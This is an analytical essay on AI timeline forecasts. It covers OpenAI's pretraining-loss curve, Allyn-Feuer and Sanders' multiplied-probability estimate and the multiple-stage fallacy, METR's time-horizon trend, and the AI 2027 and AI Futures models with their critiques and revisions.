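In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers use this measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, to compare their models and agree on safety standards.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss. At each point in a text it hasn't trained on, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, so better predictions give a lower loss.

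OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own computer code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A model would get these losses by giving every correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Cotra now works at METR. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), she and her colleagues Denain and Cunningham fitted a trend to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Feedback models such as Davidson's predict an acceleration when AI starts to do much of the research, and METR had concluded earlier that month that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress.

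A more ordinary explanation, from LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then trained with far more compute than before. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

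The earlier models fit this explanation well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4's loss after almost three years. If the recent drop is mostly delayed progress, the average rate of improvement over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the rate in either part. Loss fell by 0.15 in the roughly three and a half years between GPT-4 in early 2023 and the 2026 model with a loss of 0.76, or about 0.04 a year. That is twice the slow rate and a little over a quarter of the fast one.

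The measurements may also be misleading. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, which can affect the loss. It also used only a small amount of text for the test. Toby Ord worried that this might explain the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Measuring more models on more text would help settle the question.

Even if the acceleration is real, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, because OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each model. They therefore can't use the data to measure algorithmic progress or replace the threefold estimate. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates.

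In December, Anthropic responded to Pachocki's suggestion that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models well enough. The reply included Anthropic's own loss curve and several objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of the reply, such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which is hard to align, and would give them time to find better training methods.

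In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of these models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If closed models such as OpenAI's behave the same way, a forecast based on loss alone would miss about half of the progress.

A forecaster also needs a threshold to get a date from the loss curve. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model in effect gives each correct token a 50% chance. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months at the recent rate, 20 months at the average rate since GPT-4, and more than three years at the rate before 2026. But Pachocki's range isn't a forecast of TAI or AGI, and Yudkowsky complained that nobody had predicted which abilities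 would appear at which loss.

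## Multiplying ten conditions: the estimate of less than 1% by 2043

When measured trends replace guesses, Cotra's and Davidson's models give dates from the late 2020s to about 2040. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached a very different conclusion in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these chances to get 0.4%.

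| Group | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Technical | They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Technical | Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Production | Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production | The output of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
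| Derailment | Regulation doesn't delay AGI past 2043 | 70% |
| Derailment | Trouble that AI itself causes doesn't delay it | 90% |
| Derailment | Wars don't delay it | 70% |
| Derailment | Pandemics don't delay it | 90% |
| Derailment | Severe depressions don't delay it | 95% |

The technical conditions multiply to 3.8%, the production conditions to 28% and the derailment conditions to 38%:

0.038 × 0.276 × 0.377 ≈ 0.4%

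The milestone is much harder to reach than most in this field. Open Philanthropy, which ran the contest the paper was written for, asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. That work includes nursing, plumbing and teaching children to swim, so an AI that outperformed every scientist but couldn't use a wrench would not qualify. Neither would an AI that could do everything but cost $1,000 an hour. Sanders said he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as humans, or for AI that doubled world output.

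Multiplying Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 60% for algorithms by their 38% for avoiding derailment gives about a 23% chance of having the algorithms by 2043 without serious disruption. Most of the fall from 23% to 0.4% comes from requiring the AI to learn quickly, run cheaply, control robots and exist in huge numbers. They also expect substantially higher probabilities for later dates, so much of their doubt is about timing.

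When ten probabilities are multiplied, someone who is moderately more optimistic about every step will reach a very different forecast. If each step has a 58% chance, the product is 0.4%. It rises to 10% if each has a 79% chance, and to 50% if each has a 93% chance.

### What each step has to assume

Estimating each condition's probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold can change the result a great deal. Suppose there are five conditions, each with a 70% chance when considered separately. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If the chance of each later condition rises to 90% once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or 46%.

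Steps usually depend on each other because they share a cause. Suppose AI research is equally likely to turn out easy or hard, and each of five steps has a 95% chance of success if it is easy and 45% if it is hard, which averages to 70%. If the first step succeeds, research is more likely to be easy, so the second step's chance rises to 79%. With each further success, the chances for the remaining steps rise to 86%, 90% and 93%. The chance that all five succeed is therefore 40%. A forecaster who multiplies 70% by itself for all five steps gets 17%, less than half the correct figure, even though 70% is right for each step on its own.

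Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were aware of this. Their 46% for chips and power is much higher than the figure they would have given without assuming success at the earlier steps, because a world with nearly affordable AGI would build factories and power stations faster than we do today. They also point out that some conditional probabilities should be lower than the unconditional ones, because powerful AI might make regulation, war and engineered pandemics more likely.

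Still, it is hard to fully imagine a world in which the earlier conditions have been met. The 30% chance that war derails progress relies heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But the preceding condition is that chip production has grown enormously, and a critic pointed out that Taiwan would then probably matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate might have given too much weight to where factories are today.

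The derailment figures also depend on how early AGI would otherwise arrive. Sanders explained that he and Allyn-Feuer expected AGI to come close to 2043 if it came in time at all, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline. If AGI were on course for 2033, a war or depression would have to delay it by ten years to have the same effect. A reader who raises the technical probabilities should therefore raise the last five as well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to put in their own numbers, but changing only one row breaks the conditions the other rows depend on.

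### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several critics thought the paper was an example of a mistake Yudkowsky had described in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He had illustrated it with a political forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

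Trump's success doesn't by itself prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The 74% is better evidence because it is roughly the chance of passing the last two stages given success at the first four, and it was about three times as high as Silver's figure for that chance.

Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such forecasts. People use unconditional probabilities, and even those who know better change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 100%. The markets' 74% corresponds to roughly 90% for one stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident to anyone who hadn't seen a market price.

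The reluctance to give high numbers distorts the estimate more as the list gets longer. If ten steps each have a 97% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 74%. A forecaster who cautiously says 85% for each gets 20%. Someone who wants a low answer can also keep adding steps. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy* warns that such arguments may be especially persuasive to people who have read about overconfidence.

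The word "fallacy" is too strong if it means that nobody should multiply probabilities. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics works was Yudkowsky's most extreme example, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he wanted more cases before deciding whether the method usually makes estimates worse. He noted that businesses routinely use it to predict how many potential customers will complete a purchase. But businesses can measure how many people get through each step, and no such data exists for the steps to transformative AI, such as building enough robots once AGI algorithms have been invented.

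Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss the fallacy and deny committing it. Their probabilities run from 16% to 95%, so they don't all cluster in the middle. They also argue that 0.4% doesn't show extreme confidence, because it comes from being unsure about ten separate things. That defence works only if the ten uncertainties are largely separate. In the example of easy and hard research, one uncertainty affects all five steps, and counting it five times makes the result much too low.

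### Other routes to the same result

A chain gives the probability that every listed condition holds. If AGI could arrive without one of them, its total probability is higher:

P(AGI) = P(all ten conditions hold) + P(AGI arrives although at least one fails)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to make the second term close to zero by wording the conditions broadly, for example by not specifying a type of algorithm. Several conditions follow from the definition of the milestone. AGI can't do most work for under $25 an hour if it costs more than that to run, and it can't do physical work without some kind of body.

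The learning condition is easier to avoid. Critics pointed out that people take about ten years to learn most physical skills, so an AI that learned no faster could still finish before 2043 if it started by the early 2030s. Developers could then copy the trained system freely. Sanders replied that the condition matters most if the algorithms come late, say in 2038, when little time would remain. He also doubted that running thousands of copies in parallel would always help. A company can simulate a million games of Go overnight, but skills such as swimming or managing customer relationships need slow or expensive feedback from the real world.

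Even when a condition is necessary, the level it has to reach may depend on the others. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that AGI needs, and a more skilful AI can manage with a clumsier robot. One critic compared the paper's method to taking five quantities that each have a 50% chance of being above average and requiring all five to be. The chance of that is about 3%, but the chance that their total is above average is 50%. Sanders answered that the estimate for chips had averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs, so the model accounts for some of this, but in the model a great success on one condition can't make up for a failure on another.

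The list also has five rows for events that could slow AGI down and none for events that could speed it up. A critic suggested adding three: an international race, an expensive AGI that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of bringing AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise arrive later, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it still rises to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

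### When a good story hides the conditions

A forecaster can also easily make the opposite mistake, raising the probability by thinking of more routes just as a sceptic can lower it by adding steps. Almost all of the 14% comes from three guesses of 5%, and few people can tell whether 5% or 0.5% is right for an event of that kind. Twenty such routes, each with an independent 5% chance, would give a 64% probability that at least one works.

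A vivid story can have the same effect without any numbers. Suppose someone predicts that an AI company will automate its own research in 2028, its AIs will design excellent robots in 2029, and factories will produce them by the million until machines do most work in 2035. Each event seems to follow naturally from the last, and the details make the story easier to believe, but each added detail is another condition that has to hold. If the story contains eight conditions and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 43% chance. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts.

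The list of conditions is the most useful part of the paper. A forecaster who expects cheap AGI by 2035 and works through the list has to explain who will build the robots and where the electricity will come from. This exercise is useful even for someone who rejects every probability in the list.

### The factors in late 2026

The 60% estimate for algorithms now looks too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it partly on AI researchers' long record of overconfidence and the difficulty of solving such a hard problem in twenty years. Since then, the evaluation group METR has concluded that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress, and people have begun to argue about whether AGI is already on the market. Current methods may still fail at some physical work, but researchers have seventeen more years to improve them.

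The 40% for fast learning looks low for work on a computer, where reinforcement learning has greatly improved models at tasks with quick, reliable feedback. Whether it is too low is unclear for work in which practice is slow or mistakes injure people. In 2023 Sanders cited self-driving cars, which had needed billions of dollars and huge amounts of data to learn what teenagers learn in months.

The 16% for running costs has the largest effect on the result, and it is probably the furthest off. It relies on an estimate that matching the brain takes about a million operations per second for each synapse, or at least 10²⁰ FLOP per second in total. Cotra's estimate was 10¹⁵, a hundred thousand times lower. At her projected 2025 price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, an hour of computation at various speeds costs:

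| Computation needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (Cotra's brain estimate) | $9 |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP per second (Cotra's transformative model) | $90 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP per second | $900,000 |

AGI is therefore either already affordable to run or 36,000 times too expensive, depending on which estimate for the brain is right. Sanders said that an estimate 10 to 100 times lower would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

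Existing AI is hard to reconcile with the high estimate. A critic calculated that, by the same conversion, GPT-3 should have been about as capable as a brain with a thousand neurons. Sanders denied believing this, but if the conversion fails for language models, using it to predict the cost of AGI needs some other justification.

Even the high estimate doesn't clearly rule out cheap AGI by 2043. Compute per dollar has been growing about 1.35-fold a year, and at that rate it would take 35 years to close a 36,000-fold gap. Falling prices for open models suggest that better software adds about another threefold a year. Together, the two trends would close the gap in seven or eight years. This calculation assumes that today's software already gets as much out of each operation as the brain does, and that the software gains continue. It is therefore more a reason to doubt the 16% than a forecast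 of the price.

The question about robots remains open. Sanders argued that their bodies are a bottleneck as well as their software, because many people would gladly operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, yet companies hardly ever hire them to. That is good evidence about the robots of 2023, but remote operators also have to cope with delays and a poor sense of touch, which an AI inside the robot might not have to do.

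It is also uncertain whether the world can supply enough chips and power, and this depends on the same dispute about brains. Running a billion human-equivalent workers at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would take about a billion chips like Nvidia's H100, which together would draw roughly 700 gigawatts. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the same workforce would need a hundred thousand times as many chips and as much power. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, but that is weak evidence about whether the world can build power stations on this scale, and Crox expects electricity to limit even training runs by the early 2030s.

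The chances of war, pandemic or depression before 2043 remain uncertain. The 70% estimate for regulation also depends on political choices that forecasters often leave out by assuming no deliberate slowdown.

If these corrections raise the three technical probabilities to 90%, 70% and 70% and nothing else changes, the estimate rises from 0.4% to 4.6%. An earlier arrival leaves more time to recover from disruptions, so the chance of avoiding derailment might also rise from 38% to 60%, which would bring the estimate to 7%. Raising the probabilities for robots and chips to 80% each would bring it to 17%. To reach 50%, a forecaster would need roughly 95% for each technical condition, 90% for each production condition and 75% for avoiding derailment.

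## Extending the trend in task length: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had few measurements, so most of their ten probabilities were guesses. In 2025 METR gave forecasters a trend to extend, the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project built two forecasts on it. The first accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, and listed 2027 as one of the most likely years for AI to outperform the best human programmers. The second, from December 2025, put that milestone about five years later, mostly because the forecasters had changed their model.

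### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks that take a person between a few seconds and 30 hours. One of the shortest is picking out the shell script from four file names. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times was used as the length of each task. The researchers estimated the length of 21 others themselves. Each AI model attempted every task about eight times.

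For each model, they fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

β (beta) describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model has a 50% chance of success on a task exactly as long as its 50% horizon. If that horizon is 100 minutes and β is 0.86, the model has an 80% chance on 20-minute tasks and a 20% chance on 500-minute ones. Its 80% horizon is therefore 20 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, a ratio typical of the models they tested.

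A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, according to METR, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, and got a central date of mid-2029. Extending the faster trend since 2024 gave 2027, but that trend was based on only seven frontier models.

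The human times come from people new to the task. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performance matched what one would predict from the contractors' times. A ten-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only half an hour to two hours of work for someone who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, but improved on them at a similar rate.

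The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

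Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed this easy range after GPT-4, which may explain some of the rapid growth since 2023. It can't explain all of it, because horizons beyond that range doubled every 3.7 months in 2025, rising from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in about nine months.

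### From the trend to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but thirty times as fast. The company must also be able to run thirty copies per human research engineer on 5% of its compute. The Automated Coder, which the project adopted later, doesn't have to be as efficient.

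Lifland and Jurkovic made two models. The simpler one starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and extends the trend. Doubling times in METR's data ranged from 2.5 to 7 months, depending on the tasks and period, and they settled on 4.5.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic, who worked at METR, chose 1.5 months of work. Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought about six months would be enough on a company's real projects, but METR's tasks are tidier, so he expected an AI to need a much longer horizon on them before it could do the real work.

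They were also unsure about the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. The table shows how long each of the two main curves takes to reach a given horizon, before any other adjustment.

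| 80% horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| No limit | infinitely many | never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference adds more than two years on the exponential curve but about eight months on the superexponential one. The exact threshold therefore matters much less to someone confident in superexponential growth.

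Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than the public ones METR tests. They also assumed that AI would speed up research. In Lifland's version, AI makes algorithms improve about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of AI progress. Compute accounts for the other half and doesn't speed up, so overall progress by then is (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.75 times as fast.

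These speed-ups cut the time until a superhuman coder arrives almost in half. With every input at Lifland's median, the arrival date is January 2027 under superexponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth. When he drew the inputs at random, the median arrival date was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

### Adding the gaps between benchmarks and real work

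Lifland gave more weight to the second model, which accounts for the messiness of real projects explicitly instead of by raising the required horizon. It starts from the date when AI does about as well as the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, then adds time for each way work at an AI company is harder than those problems. The table shows the median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 rate. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed the last column.

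| What AI still has to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirtyfold speed and lower cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
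| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The largest disagreement is about work without ready-made tests. On RE-Bench, an AI can check its score at any time, and AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three for human experts. FutureSearch took this as a sign that AI depends heavily on feedback that real projects don't provide. Jurkovic found that AI performance on METR's messier tasks was 7 to 15 months behind its performance on the tidier ones. He chose a shorter gap because he expected that an AI able to manage month-long projects would already have learned much of the skill. Lifland thought the same, but added that AI had repeatedly done well on benchmarks while affecting real work less than he expected.

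*Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the AI Futures Project, gives median dates for a superhuman coder of December 2028 (Lifland), October 2027 (Jurkovic) and January 2032 (FutureSearch), after allowing for AI speeding up research. Their all-things-considered estimates were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch attributes its extra year to possible government intervention, trouble at the leading companies, and the chance that these companies won't make superhuman coders their top priority.

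A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that lists of gaps have a bad record in AI, because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the first ones. The reply was that the warning is fair, but earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what a superhuman coder needs. The row for "anything else" makes some allowance for undiscovered gaps, but nobody has data on how large that allowance should be.

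### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast and its code. Much of it concerned the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had described this curve in words, and titotal worked out the equation. After *t* months, the horizon has doubled *n* times, where:

*n* = ln(1 − *t* ÷ 45) ÷ ln 0.9

The horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, whatever its starting value. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would delay reaching Lifland's ten years by only about eight months. When a Reddit user made this change in the code, the median moved to 2035, but 2026 remained the most likely year. The forecasters had also fixed the shortening at 10%, although few inputs affect the date more.

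The case for superexponential growth is that, past some length, longer projects require few new skills. The AI Futures Project argues that people handle long projects by planning, remembering, and dividing the work into smaller goals, and that an AI with these skills could handle projects of any length. Going from a second to a day would then take more new skills than going from a year to a thousand centuries. titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

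An infinite horizon also requires a different definition from METR's. If the horizon is the longest task at which AI beats people, it becomes infinite once AI beats them at tasks of every length. METR instead measures how often AI succeeds. By that standard, even the people in its study had a horizon of about an hour, because many gave up on long tasks. An AI could be better than any programmer and still fail more often as tasks get longer.

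METR's data don't yet show the pattern that the argument predicts. Nguyen and Fithian found that each doubling of task length adds roughly the same difficulty for AI, except in the easy stretch from 2 to 30 minutes. This doesn't refute superexponential growth, because the skills that would make longer projects easy may only matter beyond the lengths METR has tested. But the forecast therefore relies on an argument about untested lengths.

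titotal also compared the model with the past. Because AI speeds up research in every version, even the "exponential" curve is superexponential in calendar time. Running the equations backwards implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, yet Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. titotal then fitted two simple curves to METR's data. They matched the past equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

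In the code, titotal found that the second model didn't use its own RE-Bench projection. The curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to past scores suggested that AI would match the best human in 2026, but the simulation instead used dates they had chosen by judgment. Lifland's ranged from September 2025 to January 2031. A graph that members of the project had shared as the forecast's prediction didn't come from the model.

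Lifland and Kokotajlo, who leads the project, agreed with titotal about the graph, promised to explain the RE-Bench dates better, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They accepted that the second model might be better without RE-Bench. But they defended using judgment where data are missing, and called their forecast the "least bad" one available. They wrote that even without superexponential growth, the rest of the model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They first said that the critique wouldn't significantly change their median, then edited the reply to say that it might.

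Lifland and Kokotajlo's reply is convincing on one technical point. titotal had shown that an unrestricted fit to the RE-Bench scores would level off almost immediately, at about 0.5. They answered that existing human solutions already score 1.0, so a higher ceiling was reasonable. They conceded that their choice of a superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary and said only that titotal's alternative seemed less plausible to them. Someone who finds both curves plausible should put much less probability on 2027.

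Lifland had already revised both models in May, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. The biggest change, accounting properly for ideas getting harder to find, delayed the first model's forecast by 13 months and the second's by 8.

In December, Lifland and Jurkovic also disclosed a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, AI should have been speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.87, but the code used 3.06. This error had made the median about nine months too early.

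### The rebuilt model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both versions with one simulation, which has three stages.

*Coding.* The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The model restates METR's trend in terms of effective compute instead of dates, so it gives the growth in horizon for each order of magnitude of compute. It then extends the trend to the horizon an Automated Coder needs, which gives a compute requirement. This requirement is based on measured performance, whereas Cotra based hers on the brain. If compute grows more slowly than expected, the requirement stays the same but the date moves later.

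As in Davidson's model, AI speeds up its own development by taking over a growing share of the work, in this case coding, and the supply of chips for experiments limits the speedup.

Lifland required a horizon of about 125 years for the Automated Coder, again because he expected performance on METR's tasks to exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Kokotajlo used a much lower figure. Thomas Kwa of METR thought that even three years was far more than an AI would need to automate most coding, and that nobody knows what a three-year horizon would mean in practice. Going from 3 years to 125 takes 5.4 doublings, which adds almost two years on an exponential curve with a four-month doubling time.

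*Research taste.* The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Taste here means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them:

research effort = experiments × taste

The model assumes that a researcher better than 99.9% of colleagues gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. AI first replaces the researchers with the worst judgment, which helps only a little. Its contribution grows once its judgment is better than that of most researchers, and the stage ends when it matches the best researchers.

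*Full automation.* In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the question is whether better taste alone can keep speeding it up. Here *m* is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β (not METR's β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If nothing else improves, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β ÷ *m* − 1) times as long as the one before. With the median inputs, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so the acceleration fades. It continues by itself only if *m* is greater than β, as Davidson's did only when *r* was above 1. In 38% of the simulations, *m* was greater than β.

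In the April model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The rise to superintelligence is therefore typically slower in the new model, though growing compute still helps. Some runs go from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in only months, while in others progress slows until the company gets more chips.

### Where the five years came from

With every input set to Lifland's median, the new model gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder. The comparable April date is the one for superexponential growth, January 2027, because the new median inputs also produce superexponential growth. Lifland broke down the difference roughly as follows.

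| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New input values, mainly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments now need compute | about 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from measured 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had predicted. Most of the rest came from changes to how the model treats research. The April model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, even as ideas got harder to find. It had also overestimated how much AI systems well short of a superhuman coder would speed up research, and the bug caused about half of that error.

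The five-year difference is between two calculations that each use a single value for every input. The forecasters' own beliefs moved less. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's went from 2031 to the beginning of 2035. Several newspapers made the change look larger by comparing the old most likely year with a new median, or with the date calculated from median inputs. In the April model with gaps, for example, Lifland's most likely year was 2027 but his median was December 2028.

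The shape of the horizon trend still matters a great deal in the new model. Kokotajlo tested it by changing one or two inputs at a time:

| Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Superexponential growth | 2029 |
| Exponential growth | 2034 |
| Exponential growth, doubling about every four months | 2030 |

Rejecting superexponential growth therefore delays the date by five years, or by only one if the fast pace since 2024 continues. Kokotajlo doubted that he should keep the other inputs fixed. In his interpretation, an exponential horizon never reaches the point where AI beats people at tasks of every length, so anyone who prefers that curve must define "horizon" differently and perhaps choose another threshold. The same sensitivity bothered Kwa, who notes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this one input could move the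 Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His alternative model leaves out time horizons.

### What the forecasters believed after running the model

Neither forecaster simply adopted the model's dates.

| Estimate, December 2025 | Model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: median for the Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland: 90th percentile for the Automated Coder | 2062 | 2085 |
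| Kokotajlo: median for the Automated Coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo: median for the Superhuman AI Researcher | 2030 | 2031 |

Lifland moved the date later mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. In April he had set his median more than a year after the model's for the same reason, and the corrections since then had supported that choice. This time he made a smaller allowance relative to his concern about errors, because he and his colleagues had tested the new model much more thoroughly. His other reason was that training data improves in step with algorithms in the model, but may not in reality if AI-generated text and tasks are a poor substitute for human ones.

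For Top-Expert-Dominating AI, Lifland instead chose a median 1.5 years earlier than the model's. The model leaves out the possibility of AI speeding up chip design, chip production or the wider economy, and he expected all of these to matter once AI had automated coding. He raised the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. Applying the same adjustment to every milestone, such as adding two years, would have missed this, because correcting for the model's omissions delays one milestone and brings another forward.

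Kokotajlo felt that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, given how much AI had improved in the previous five, and he had private information that pointed to earlier dates. His reasons for expecting it later were that AI still couldn't learn continually from experience as people do, and that it needed far more examples than they do. He thought AI might automate research without overcoming either weakness, but he wasn't sure.

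He also attributed the fast growth of time horizons since 2024 to companies using much more reinforcement learning, rather than to a superexponential trend. Progress on other benchmarks, where nobody expects a superexponential trend, had sped up at the same time. He argued that companies couldn't keep increasing reinforcement learning at the same pace once it took up most of their training compute, so he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

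In the end Kokotajlo moved the model's dates back by a year out of caution and widened the distribution in both directions. He gave about a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. As a rough check, he extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. He gave this less weight than the model because fast-growing industries have always levelled off.

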